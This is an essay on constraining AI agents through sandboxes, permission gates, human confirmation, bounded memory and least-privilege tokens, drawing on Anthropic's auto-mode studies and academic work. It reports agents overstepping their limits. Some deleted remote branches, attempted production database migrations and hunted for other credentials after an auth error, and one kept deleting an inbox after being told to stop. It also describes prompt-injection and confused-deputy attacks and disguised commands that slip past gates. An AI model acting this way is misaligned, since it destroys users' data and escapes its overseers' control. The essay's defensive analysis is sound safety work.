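# Keeping Limits on AI Agents as Binding Safety Commitments: Memory, Permissions, Human Confirmation, Sandboxes and Least Privilege

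## The five limits and the proposal to keep them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. The tools are ordinary software that reads a file, runs a command or sends an email. The model itself only produces text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, a surrounding program called the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model makes no further requests or the harness stops it. Brooker, an engineer who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, points out in *Agent Safety is a Box* that running the model does nothing to the world by itself. Brooker is concerned with the agent's side effects, which all pass through the harness.

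Developers can restrict an AI agent without changing its model. They can limit what it carries from one session to the next, check its tool calls against rules, pause it for a person's approval, isolate the computer it works on, and give it few access rights. Most of these limits are product choices that a company can relax in one update. Users can often relax them too. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting that turns off every permission prompt. The proposal would make some of the limits binding commitments, meaning promises that their maker cannot drop without a penalty or another party's consent.

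### One request, five limits

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents did something their users had not intended. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one case, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a shared body of code. Some branches exist only on a programmer's own machine (local), and others on the server the whole team uses (remote). The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches. Suppose the user also wants an emailed report when the job is finished.

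**Bounded memory** is a cap on what an agent can carry from one session or task to the next. Under a strict cap, the agent starts with only the request, the code and perhaps a short file of project notes. Without a cap, it might treat an approval the user gave last month for another project as still valid. It might also retain an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page it read during an earlier task.

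The harness starts the agent inside a **sandbox**, an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. This job needs a copy of the code, a connection to the code server and a way to hand over an email. On the programmer's ordinary laptop, the agent could also reach other projects, saved passwords and live systems. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent tried to run migrations, which restructure stored data, on a production database.

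The agent needs a credential to delete anything on the server. **Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access rights its present task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Here, that would be a token that works on one code repository and expires within the hour. If the sandbox lets the agent reach the server, the token still limits what the agent can do there. In another logged case, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. If it had found one with broad rights, it could have gone from doing a clean-up job to having access to everything its user can access.

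**Permission gating** checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. A sensible policy for this job lets the agent list branches, holds any command that deletes a remote branch, and allows email only to the user's address. Anthropic's default rules, quoted at length by the programmer Willison, class the deletion of remote branches as destructive. Without a gate, an agent that guesses wrong about which branches are old can delete them immediately, and it can email a report that quotes private code to anyone.

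The held command then goes to a person. **Human confirmation** is a rule that a specified kind of action runs only after a person approves it. The user reads the list, sees that two of the branches belong to a colleague who is on leave, and removes them. Without this check, the command would delete the colleague's unfinished work from the server, and it could be restored only if someone had a copy.

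Developers can choose how often a user has to step in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and argues that developers can set it independently of the agent's capability. The paper ranks five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user, and the branch request would go differently at each level.

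| Level | User's role | The branch request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user does the clean-up; the agent suggests commands on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the list, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's preferences on the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck or needs sign-off on the deletion |
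| 5 | Observer | The agent deletes and reports; the user has a log and an off-switch |

Human confirmation separates level 4 from level 5. The sandbox, the gate and the narrow token do not change an agent's level, because an agent can run for days with nobody watching and still be unable to touch more than one repository. Feng and colleagues use a separate term, agency, for the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator and works unsupervised in the background has low agency and high autonomy. A commitment to limit one therefore does not limit the other. One limit can, however, stand in for another. Feng and colleagues think level 5 is hardest to justify in the open world and may be defensible inside a closed environment, where the agent's actions have no outside consequences.

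### Limits outside the model

A developer could aim for the same results by training a model to ask before deleting a colleague's work, for example, and not to search for exposed passwords. But training only makes such behaviour likely. An architectural limit is a restriction that the harness or the computing environment enforces, so it holds whatever the model outputs.

Such a limit can reassure someone who distrusts the model's motives. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared branch for its own. It may follow instructions that an attacker planted in something it read. Or it may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. These are hard to tell apart from the outside, and people who study AI risk worry most about the fourth. But a limit that blocks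 a deletion blocks it in all four cases, so nobody has to work out what the model was trying to do.

Brooker reaches a similar position from engineering. People want agents because they are flexible, and a safety method that works inside the agent has to constrain the same flexibility that makes it useful. He would put a "box" around it instead: a deterministic layer, outside the agent, that fixes which tools it can call and what it can do with them. If the box allows one refund per order and never more than the purchase price, a shop can work out its largest possible loss without knowing anything about the latest trick for misleading the model. (His employer sells products that implement such a box, and he uses them as his illustrations.)

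A limit gives assurance only about the actions it restricts. If an agent is allowed to email its user, a limit on recipients won't stop it from sending that user a false report. The agent must also be unable to change the limit. Claude Code keeps its permission settings in configuration that an agent with enough access could edit, so Anthropic's default rules block attempts to edit it.

An instruction such as "do not use the internet" belongs with the trained restrictions, even though it is in the harness. A developer writes it into the prompt, the text that the harness gives the model along with the user's request. If the model requests a web page anyway and the network is open, the page loads. The instruction works only as far as training has made the model follow instructions, and a planted instruction can compete with it. Removing the sandbox's network connection is an architectural limit,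 because the same request then fails. Anthropic's configuration guide makes a comparable distinction. A line in a project's notes such as "never force push" (a force push overwrites history on the server) steers the model, while an explicit "ask" rule in the settings always brings up a confirmation prompt when a command matches it. The guide advises users to choose between them according to how firm the boundary must be. However, a rule for commands that begin with "git push" misses the same push with an extra option placed after "git".

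The other case is automated review, in which a second model makes the gate's decision. By the same test, this gate is only partly architectural. The agent cannot skip it, because the harness runs nothing until the second model has replied, but the reply itself is trained behaviour. In Anthropic's version, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's own prose, so the agent cannot argue for its plan. The reviewer still let through 17% of a set of 52 real overeager actions. A developer could therefore commit to putting every risky call through such a gate, but it could not promise in the same sense that the gate will stop every unwanted deletion. It could only offer an error rate. Human approval has much the same limit, since the harness can guarantee that somebody is asked but not that they read the list.

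### Where the ideas come from

All five limits are older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run another party's program on private data without the program leaking the data to that party. He listed several ways it could leak. The program could write the data to a file its owner can read. Less obviously, it could encode a few bits in the bill for its services, or signal to a second program by slowing the machine down. The simplest rule that would prevent all these leaks was to forbid the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought that impractical, so he allowed it to call programs that the customer trusts or that are under the same confinement.

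The modern sandbox descends from this work, and so in a way does bounded memory, because Lampson's confined program has to be memoryless. A program that can store data between calls could keep the data and give it to its owner later. Lampson also remarked that confinement is a constraint someone can impose when a program runs, rather than an intrinsic property of the program. An architectural limit can therefore hold for a model whose workings nobody understands, but it can also be gone the next time the model runs.

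Saltzer and Schroeder set out least privilege as a design principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should have only the rights the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, which is essentially permission gating. Their glossary also defines a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. It is similar to human confirmation, since its purpose is to allow human judgment about whether the access is needed.

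Writers on advanced AI came to the subject separately. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of an early AI safety charity, Karnofsky criticized the charity for ignoring the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or reject. In his scheme, both kinds of program calculate which action would best serve some measure. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows it to a person along with its likely effects. Karnofsky believed that programmers could nearly always choose to build a tool. Given the branch request, a tool would print the list of old branches and stop. An agent under human confirmation behaves like a tool for the actions that the rule names and like an ordinary agent for the rest.

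Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. LessWrong, an online forum, defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time, unlike a system that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. Agents would still be possible, as one class of product among others. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern objected to the tool proposal on the grounds that tool AIs tend to become agents. He also argued that a system able to change the world can make its own questions easier to answer, and that people can misuse even a safely boxed tool.

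### The argument in five premises

The argument for turning such limits into binding commitments depends on five claims:

1. The limits reduce harm.
2. Someone can state them precisely enough to tell keeping them from breaking them.
3. Their cost in lost usefulness is bearable.
4. Competitors will not undo them.
5. Outsiders can check whether a developer complies.

Someone can accept the first three claims and still reject the conclusion. For example, a developer might correctly believe that human confirmation prevents accidents with tolerable drawbacks, yet drop it when a rival does.

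Anthropic's log gives some support to the first claim, since it records actions that a gate or a narrower token would have stopped. But these are accidents on the scale of a lost branch or a leaked script, and they don't show whether the same limits would hold against a capable model that was working to get around them. The second claim depends largely on how a limit is worded. "No deletion of a remote branch without a person's approval" is fairly precise, but "No consequential action without approval" is vague, and Feng and colleagues treat the reliable recognition of consequential actions as an open problem.

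By default, Claude Code waits for approval before every file change and every shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but acknowledges that it keeps users from starting a large task and walking away.

Karnofsky addressed the difficulty with the fourth claim in 2012, when some people told him that developers would choose agents over tools to outrun other teams. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would ignore safety theory too, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Developers would still be racing, so the proposal would depend more on enforcement, and therefore on the fifth claim. How much more depends on who makes the commitment. A company willing to lose business could keep a promise whatever its rivals did, at least while its money lasted. A government can bind every developer in its jurisdiction,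 but only if it can find out what they are running.

### Advocates and critics

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for limits of this kind. Its four authors, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, rank systems by how much control the model has over the program around it. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model picks between two branches of the program, chooses tools and their inputs, and decides whether to carry on with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The researchers identified fourteen values, such as privacy and accuracy, from product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier literature, and judged how each is affected as the model gains control. They found that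 some benefits, including efficiency and assistance, grow with autonomy, but that safety, security and privacy get worse. They saw no clear benefit to full autonomy. They recommend semi-autonomous systems, reliable ways for people to override them, and new methods to verify that an agent stays within its limits.

This is a reasoned classification, not a measurement of harm. It also awkwardly puts coding agents at the top of the scale, because they write and run new code all the time. The paper's introduction defines fully autonomous systems more narrowly, as those that write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". On that reading, an agent that runs its own scripts inside a sandbox, with a token for one repository, is still semi-autonomous, and removing the sandbox would make the same model fully autonomous. The position of Mitchell and colleagues then comes close to a demand that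 developers keep architectural limits.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. He wants them to favour "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties or stays under guaranteed control. By a guarantee he means an estimated probability of failure and a reason to believe the estimate, where possible a mathematical proof, for example that a human can always shut the system down. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Developers who could show that a system is weak, narrow or passive would get a safe harbour from that liability. A capable model kept passive by its harness might qualify, which would give companies a financial reason to keep the harness.

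Aguirre's plan, however, relies on hard caps on computation rather than on the harness. The caps are 10²⁷ operations in total behind any model's output and 10²⁰ per second while it runs. He argues that software crosses borders easily and its owner can modify it instantly, while the specialised chips are scarce, countable and made by a handful of firms. He also warns that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Both points count against a commitment that is only a promise about the harness. Such a commitment may still have value, but something other than the software has to enforce it.

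Companies that build agents reply that effort is better spent on telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, and on interrupting people less, than on rigid rules. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and that people who click "approve" that often stop paying close attention. It considers sandboxes safer, but says that every new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring the network breaks the isolation. Feng and colleagues add that when material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's involvement may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

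Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and it says its automated gate is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The 93% figure also doesn't show what was in the other 7%. If the remote deletions were in that 7%, the prompts worked as intended. The objection is still strong against a rule that requires approval for everything, but much weaker against a token that expires in an hour or a prompt that appears only when an agent is about to delete something that belongs to the whole team.

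## Human confirmation of actions

A confirmation rule must specify which actions need a person's approval, what that person sees before deciding, and what happens if nobody responds. Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic documents in detail how it handles each of these and changed some of this behavior during 2026.

Until August, the default was what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, in which the agent needs approval for file changes, shell commands and most network access but can read the project's files without asking. The user sees the command and can approve it, refuse it or choose "don't ask again". Anthropic's browser agent similarly lets a person allow one action, allow everything on the website, or refuse, according to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

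A confirmation rule is much weaker if silence counts as consent, because an agent working overnight would then get everything it asked for. In Anthropic's Claude Code, silence generally counts as refusal. When another program runs the agent with no person present, the harness denies any call that needs approval, unless the user approved that kind of call in advance. Even in modes that skip routine prompts, a command to delete the user's home directory, or another location that would be disastrous to lose, triggers a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown, and the command doesn't run if nobody answers in time. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code stops asking and refuses such commands immediately until the user sends a new message.

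The harness has to require the user's confirmation, because an agent may not follow a prompt that tells it to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but only in a prompt. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

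### Approving commands, approving plans and watching

Approving a plan lets the user judge the whole task, whereas approving a single command means judging one step, often in the middle of other work. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and explores, then writes a proposal, and the harness normally blocks edits to the code until the user approves. The user can rewrite the proposal in a text editor or send it back with comments. For the request to "clean up old branches", a plan that mentioned remote branches would have given the user a chance to limit the deletion to local ones. A prompt to approve the finished command would show a deletion and a pattern of branch names, which is harder to interpret.

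Approving a plan in Claude Code doesn't bind the agent to it, though. After approval, Claude Code switches to automated review or a prompt for each edit, whichever the user picked, and enforces that rather than the plan. The older version of the Chrome side panel holds the agent to the websites listed in its plan, and any other site needs a fresh approval. The newer version has no plan to approve.

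Many experienced users seem to rely on watching an agent live and interrupting it, rather than on human confirmation, in which a person approves an action before it runs. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The researchers concluded that people move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

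That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, as the researchers acknowledge. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five reasons they list. Users also can't interrupt in time to stop a deletion that takes a second. And they would have to watch the screen for a long time during the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile), which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

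Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This behaviour comes from training rather than an architectural limit.

### The August 2026 study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people notice a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

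The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's form of automated review, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused, leaving 110 that both allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone, and people would still have had to answer every prompt.

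The results show signs of approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people must approve many mostly harmless requests. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing testers who saw it early with testers who saw it late. Fatigue also explains only part of the failure, because about five in six of the testers who saw the command early still approved it.

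Anthropic's figures from ordinary use are consistent with this. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March, but they rejected 39% of plans.

Many users had also removed prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a script can do most of what a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

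A developer could therefore keep its promise to ship a confirmation prompt while the prompt protected fewer and fewer sessions. A binding commitment would have to state whether users may switch the prompt off.

### How automated review works in Claude Code

Auto mode puts a second model, a classifier, in the person's place. The process has five steps:

1. A separate probe scans the web pages, files and tool output that the agent reads. If something looks like a planted instruction, the probe adds a warning before the agent sees it.
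2. When the agent requests an action, the harness applies the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, and an "ask" rule still brings up a prompt. Narrow "allow" rules count too, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let commands skip the review.
3. The harness lets through read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder.
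4. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to err towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, it examines the same material again and reasons before it decides.
5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

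The classifier has to judge what a command would do, even if the command looks harmless. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked this because the role granted far more access than the user had requested.

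In March 2026, Anthropic measured the errors after the first verdict and after both stages, on three sets of actions.

| Set of actions | Type of error | First verdict only | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

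The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through, to 17%. Anthropic chose this balance for convenience. A company that had committed to a maximum rate of missed dangerous actions could drop the second stage and accept about twenty times as many false alarms. The 17% figure is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

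In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Under Anthropic's current, stricter rules, saying "you can force-push" without naming the branch doesn't lift the block, and an approval normally covers only one action.

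Outside firms have also attacked the system on Anthropic's behalf. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with an attacker hiding instructions in material the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result.

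Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, asks for more independent confirmation. He imagines an agent following a software package's instructions to fetch some model files before running the tests, using a malicious tool that sends the user's data away. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against this. A person asked to approve the command would probably do no better, since it looks like routine preparation.

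### From experiment to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for one of its business plans, and made it generally available on 10 July. On 7 August it announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The change took effect a week later (Hall, 2026, *PSA*, 9to5Mac). Later versions extended the default to every plan and to the third-party cloud services that offer Claude.

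In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Some users of these apps are not programmers. Anyone who had already chosen a different default in Claude Code could keep it, and organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode. For most other users, approving nearly every change became optional instead of the default less than five months after auto mode first appeared.

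Other companies offer a similar choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems that covers five commercial agents, concludes that the only alternative to repeated approval is often an automated reviewer that users can control little or not at all. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has one called Auto-review.

### Whether people can catch mistakes

The 13.6% figure doesn't show that human confirmation is worthless, because the testers were not working on their own projects. They would have lost nothing if a command had wiped a disk in the test environment, while someone working on their own code has more to lose and a better idea of what belongs there. The 97% approval rate doesn't show it either, since most of those prompts were probably harmless.

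Anthropic also designed the study, and it sells the product that replaces the prompts. Willison, who has no commercial interest in that product, accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, so the direction of the result is believable. Somebody else would need to repeat the study to confirm the size of the gap.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also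 cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the harmful share of flagged auto-mode sessions would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

Yan's experiment had very different results. Yan recruited 113 people who don't work in software, and each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and approved 94% of the necessary ones.

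The two studies used different actions, so the 59.6% and 13.6% figures aren't directly comparable. But Yan's participants had no real money or messages at stake either, so indifference can't be the only reason Anthropic's testers did badly. Yan's study used only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. Participants also distinguished between actions. Among those who decided on each action individually, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that they were travelling. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person who hadn't asked for travel insurance might be glad of the offer.

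A second group in Yan's experiment had automated review, in which a model handled the actions it considered safe and referred the rest to the participant. The model referred all seven cases of overreach, so every failure came from a participant's decision. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of the cases, slightly less than those who saw every action.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved about two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. This was the worst result of the three groups, although the count excludes people who chose "never". It suggests that people like to keep the decision open, and that being asked doesn't by itself lead them to refuse.

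The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence that users engage with plans than that they catch danger. Sending a plan back is an ordinary part of agreeing on what to do, and users may reject a plan because it is clumsy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in, helps explain the difference. The most common reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People know what they wanted and can check a plan against it, but they are less practised at reading a command for its side effects.

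In the survey, 63% of respondents required approval or a warning before risky actions, yet 64% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. This was nearly as common (61%) among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was more common among respondents who knew of security or privacy problems with agents than among those who knew of none (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. People in safety-critical work also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey.

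These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. The share of respondents who often approved actions without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services, so people seem to pay somewhat more attention when the stakes are obvious. Developers who inspected "diffs", line-by-line displays of changes, were also less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive kinds of action without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check.

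### Confirmation for a short list of actions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* ends with advice to policymakers. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. The advice suits the company's commercial interests, but the August study and the survey both support the first point. The second is harder to turn into a commitment, because "in a position to intervene" is vague and intervening is no use after an irreversible action.

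A narrower rule that avoids both problems could read: "Before an agent permanently deletes shared data, moves money, publishes private material or changes access rights, the harness must show a person the action's exact target and effect. The action runs only if that person approves it. Silence counts as refusal, and neither the agent nor the user can turn the rule off."

Such a rule would interrupt people much less often. Anthropic's researchers used a model to assess almost a million tool calls made by its customers' agents, and it classed 0.8% as irreversible. This figure is rough because the model judged each call without seeing the whole task. Developers also seem willing to accept such a rule. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade people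 to give agents more freedom, 59% of the answers mentioned firmer boundaries, a clearer view of what the agent does, or a way to undo it.

In every mode, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website. It is not allowed to make purchases or permanently delete files at all.

The proposal's weak point is its assumption that people read rare prompts carefully. Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts, which gives that assumption some support. But the people in Yan's automated-review group saw ten prompts instead of 18 and were no more likely to refuse the overreach. None of these studies tested prompts that appear only once or twice a day, on work that matters to the person answering. Wu and colleagues propose, as hypotheses for later studies, that attention falls as requests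 accumulate and that previewing an action's effects leads to better decisions.

A stronger reason to keep a person in the process is that the user can say directly whether they agreed to an action. Anthropic's classifier usually recognised dangerous actions but misjudged whether the user had agreed to them. Getting better at detecting danger will not help a model work out what somebody meant by "old branches". Under the short-list rule, software picks out the dangerous actions, which it does better than most people, and the user only has to say whether they want each one. The confirmation prompt should therefore name the branches and their owners, so that the user doesn't have to work out what a bare command would delete.

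The part of the proposed rule about switching it off would change current practice most. Claude Code's prompt before deleting a home directory comes close to the rule, but a user who has bypassed the other checks can also turn this one off, with a setting whose name includes "even more dangerously skip permissions". The prompt also appears only if the harness recognises the command. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some deletions and that it covers only two commands. An agent can therefore delete the same files in other ways without triggering the prompt.

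## Permission gating and least privilege

A permission gate can only stop actions it recognises. Claude Code's check on deletions, for example, has to detect dangerous deletions in a line of free text. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a design that lets the agent submit something easier to check.

### From tool call to execution

Jing, an independent researcher, divides the work among four roles: a planner that drafts actions, a gate that judges them, an executor that runs them and an auditor that reviews the records. The principle, separation of duties, comes from accounting, where the person who requests a payment may not also approve it. An action goes through these stages:

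1. The planner proposes an action, either as a shell command or as a structured form. The form gives an operation from a fixed list, the full path of each file and any other details, so the gate doesn't have to interpret shell syntax.
2. The gate compares the proposal with a policy file of 17 rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" sends the action to a person, and silence counts as refusal.
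3. The gate computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the exact file that will run, and ties the approval to it.
4. The executor computes the fingerprint again. It runs the file only if the two match and nobody has used the approval before.
5. Each stage adds an entry to a log, which the auditor reviews on a schedule. The agent cannot edit the log, the gate or the policy.

Jing added the fingerprint and the single-use approval after earlier versions failed. In one version, an agent could get approval for a harmless script, then change its contents and run it. In another, it could reuse an old approval. Jing found both faults by running attacks, not by reviewing the design. With the executor checking the fingerprint, the system blocked 90.3% of tampering and forgery attacks, up from 61.3%.

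The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks and 117 disguised dangerous commands that could run. Some disguises write a file path in an unusual form, and others delete a file through Python. With no gate, 98.3% of the disguised commands got through. A gate that matched the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%, the full four-role system to 30.8%, and the same system inside a sandbox to 7.7%. The gate refused none of the ordinary tasks, but 6 of the 54 (11.1%) failed in the sandbox because it allowed writing in fewer places than the policy did.

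In these figures, Jing counts every "ask" as approved, which is a pessimistic assumption about attacks but hides how often the system would have interrupted ordinary work. Most of the results also come from combining verdicts with a model of how the sandbox behaves, not from running the commands. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands on the real system, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those (7.6%) took effect. That rate is close to the prediction, but the model had not predicted that any of those five commands would succeed. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted folder, on another drive, without any warning.

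### Choosing which rights to grant

Least privilege determines what the gate's policy should allow. It matters even when an agent is trying to do its job, because of the confused deputy problem. This is when someone tricks a program into using its rights on their behalf. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, illustrate this with a reported attack on agents connected to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) of a public project. An attacker has posted an issue telling the agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents. The attacker can't open those repositories, but the agent can. Planting instructions in material that an agent reads is called prompt injection.

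With an older type of GitHub access token, the agent in this example can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. The summary needs two read-only tools in one repository. A token with only those rights would have prevented the attack, but it would be too narrow for the user's next request, to fix a failing build.

Unlike an ordinary program, an agent needs different permissions for different requests. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare agents with phone apps. An app's developer picks its permissions from a fixed list, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code to read, only a request such as "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The system has to work out from that sentence that the agent may open issue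 745, write in its comment box and touch nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the rights have to change. Wiping the agent's context and starting again is safe but loses its work so far. If the context is kept, the new rights have to be worked out while it still contains text from strangers. The issue may also refer to a second issue that a good summary would cover, and following that reference looks much like following a planted instruction.

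The rights an agent needs also depend on how it decides to do the job. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that could prepare a report from approved records on the user's own machine, or could collect a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every right it uses, even though the task can be done without the extra ones. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first for a plan π whose required permissions A(π) fall within the permissions G that it already has (A(π) ⊆ G). It would ask for more only if no such plan gives a good enough result.

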